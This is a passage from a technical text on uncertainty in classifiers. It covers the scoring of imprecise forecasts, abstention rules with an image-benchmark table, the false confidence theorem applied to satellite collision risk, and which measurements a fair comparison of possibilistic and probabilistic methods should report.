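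A cautious owner who uses the upper bound closes the henhouse every time, at a loss of 1 per photograph. If only 2% of such photographs show a fox, leaving it open would lose 0.4 on average, so caution adds an unnecessary loss of 0.6 per photograph. An owner who uses a calibrated probability of 0.02 leaves the henhouse open and avoids this extra loss. But if a network outputs 0.02 and the actual frequency is 8%, the owner still leaves it open and loses 1.6 on average. Bounds are preferable when such errors are likely and cause large losses, and when the decision can wait for more information.

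### Scoring imprecise forecasts

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Evaluating possibility degrees requires a comparable score for sets of probabilities. Lindley's argument doesn't provide one, because he scored a single number per event.

An imprecise forecaster has no single expected score to maximise. Someone who believes the probability of rain lies between 0.5 and 0.7 has a range of expected scores for each report they could make, and these ranges often overlap. Singh and colleagues cite several theorems that rule out strictly proper scores for such forecasts, and recover these results for forecasters who know nothing about how others will use the report.

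Singh and colleagues involve the person who will act on the forecast. This person has some rule for turning a set of probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or preparing for the worst case. A forecaster who knows the rule can resolve their indecision, but may also be able to report something other than their real belief. With averaging, for example, "exactly 0.6" may score as well as "0.5 to 0.7". The researchers therefore choose the rule at random and tell the forecaster only how probable each rule is. In a simplified version, the score sometimes uses the lower end of the reported interval and sometimes the upper end, so the forecaster does best by reporting both ends truthfully.

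This scheme suits a forecaster who can change a report in response to incentives. For comparing trained classifiers, Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, proposes a simpler measure that combines the predicted credal set's distance from the correct answer with its nonspecificity, using a parameter to weight the two. The ranking of two classifiers can depend on this parameter, for instance if one has narrow bounds that are often wrong and the other has wide bounds that rarely are. It is better to publish results for a range of parameter values than for just one.

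### When to abstain

A classifier can abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Its coverage is the proportion of cases it still answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Abstaining when the top class has low necessity means abstaining when the top probability p_1 is low under the most specific transformation, or when the margin p_1 − p_2 is low under the antipignistic transformation.

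If the probabilities are fully calibrated, the top probability p_1 is a better criterion than the margin for avoiding errors, because the chance of an error is 1 − p_1. For example, the outputs (0.55, 0.45, 0) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have margins of 0.10 and 0.25, so a rule based on the margin would favor answering the second case. But the classifier is wrong in 50% of cases like the second and only 45% of cases like the first. With two classes the rules are equivalent, since the margin is 2p_1 − 1. The margin makes more sense when the aim is to flag cases where two classes have similar probabilities, for example because an expert could easily decide between them.

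Chau and colleagues tested several criteria on four image collections, though not the margin. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining ones as the share of rejected images rose from 0 to 90%. The table gives the results in percent:

| Criterion for rejecting | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 87.3 | 96.7 | 85.3 | 86.9 |
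| High second probability | 86.3 | 97.7 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| High nonspecificity of the conformal degrees | 87.3 | 97.8 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Many classes with a conformal degree above 0.05 | 86.1 | 94.6 | 84.1 | 86.5 |

When the score is 1 minus the class probability, using all the conformal degrees works better than counting the classes above one level, but its advantage over the top probability is less consistent. With three other common scores, the top probability did better than all five measures that Chau and colleagues computed from the full set of conformal degrees, in all seven settings they tested.

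Better calibration does not necessarily improve abstention. In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling made the confidences far more accurate but did not change their order, so the model would have referred the same cases to a person.

When a system can abstain, validity limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, but they can still be a large share of the answers it gives. Suppose the system answers only if every class except the top one has a degree of at most 0.1. When it answers wrongly, the true class has a degree of at most 0.1, which under validity happens in at most 10% of all cases on average. If the system answers 200 out of 1,000 cases, the guarantee therefore permits an average of 100 errors, which is half of the answers.

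### False confidence

The most ambitious argument for valid bounds concerns unknown quantities, such as the distance between two satellites. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how operators estimate the risk of a collision. The standard method computes a probability distribution for the satellites' relative position and adds up the probability of the positions in which they would collide. If the standard deviation of the position is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the calculated probability of a collision is never above 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a head-on collision, because the distribution is spread over a much larger area than the satellites. The operator is therefore always at least 99.5% confident of safety, and less precise data would raise this confidence further.

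A lower alarm threshold detects more collisions, but it still misses many when position errors are large. One NASA group treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. This threshold detects 91% of head-on collisions when position errors are 10 times the combined radius, 65% when they are 20 times the radius, and none when they are above about 34 times.

The false confidence theorem generalises this problem. Suppose a method turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over an unknown continuous quantity. For any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a false proposition about the quantity that the method would give a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a proportion p of repeated datasets.

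The proof uses a very small interval around θ. The probability of this interval is at most its width times the density's maximum. If the interval is small enough, this product is almost always below α. The proposition that the unknown value lies outside the interval is false, but it almost always has a probability above 1 − α.

Valid possibility degrees rule this out, because if a proposition A is false, θ lies outside A and the necessity N(A) is at most 1 − π(θ). N(A) can therefore be 1 − α or more only if π(θ) is at most α, which happens in at most a fraction α of data sets.

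Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that probability can avoid the problem if used differently. A confidence distribution looks like a Bayesian posterior, but its intervals must contain the true value with the stated frequency. They constructed one directly for the distance between the satellites and tested it on a pair whose true distance was 1.99, just below the collision threshold of 2. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only about 5% of the simulated data sets, however noisy the data were. The Bayesian method became more confident in a miss as the noise increased.

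This solves the collision problem and shows that the fault lay partly in how the standard method handled the distance. Balch and colleagues note that the theorem still applies to confidence distributions, but the false propositions it guarantees may be ones that nobody would ask about, such as "the distance is not between 1.9899 and 1.9901". They accept that one has to check in each application whether the affected propositions matter. A remaining drawback is that each quantity of interest may need its own confidence distribution. For example, the one for the distance does not follow from those for the two coordinates. A valid possibility distribution for the position covers every question about it, but usually with wider bounds.

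A Bayesian can also object that the theorem fixes one true value and varies only the data. If true values vary from case to case with the frequencies stated in the prior, the posterior probabilities are correct on average. This defence works when the prior comes from past cases, but not when a uniform prior is chosen out of ignorance.

The theorem matters less for classifiers than its name suggests, because it concerns continuous quantities. With three classes, there is no arbitrarily small set around the true class. The theorem is more relevant to distributions over a network's parameters or over the class probabilities.

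Even there, possibility degrees are not necessarily valid. The relative likelihoods in the coin example are possibility degrees for a single unknown probability, and with plenty of data, the true value has a relative likelihood of 0.1 or less in only about 3% of cases. For the probabilities of ten classes, the rate is about 87%. With more free values to adjust, the best-fitting vector of probabilities fits random variation in the data more closely, which lowers the relative likelihood of the true vector. Such degrees would need recalibration before anyone could read them as bounds on error rates.

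### What a fair comparison should measure

A comparison of possibilistic and probabilistic methods should start from the same trained network and give every method the same held-out data. Otherwise a conformal method has an advantage over a softmax output that nobody has recalibrated. The natural candidates are the original softmax probabilities, the recalibrated ones, direct conversions of both, and conformal degrees. For each method, the following results would be useful where they apply:

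| Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, Brier score and negative log-likelihood | the quality of the probabilities |
| Reliability diagram, and ECE with several numbers of bins | whether confidence is too high or too low |
| How often the true class has a degree of at most 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | degrees that are too low |
| Average fuzziness or nonspecificity | degrees that are too high |
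| Selective risk at each level of coverage | usefulness for abstention |
| Average cost of decisions for several ratios of costs | what the bounds gain or lose in practice |

Researchers should repeat these measurements for each class, for recognisable groups such as night photographs, and for data from another source. They should also remove near-duplicates before dividing the data.

If the degrees feed into rules, the final conclusions need their own test, because combining many predictions with the minimum rule can break dominance even when the bounds for each image are correct. This test needs many examples. In the experiments on adding 100-digit numbers, each run had only 50 test sums. A valid method would give the correct sum a degree of 0.01 or less, on average, at most once every two runs, so one run is hardly enough to distinguish it from a method with several times that error rate.
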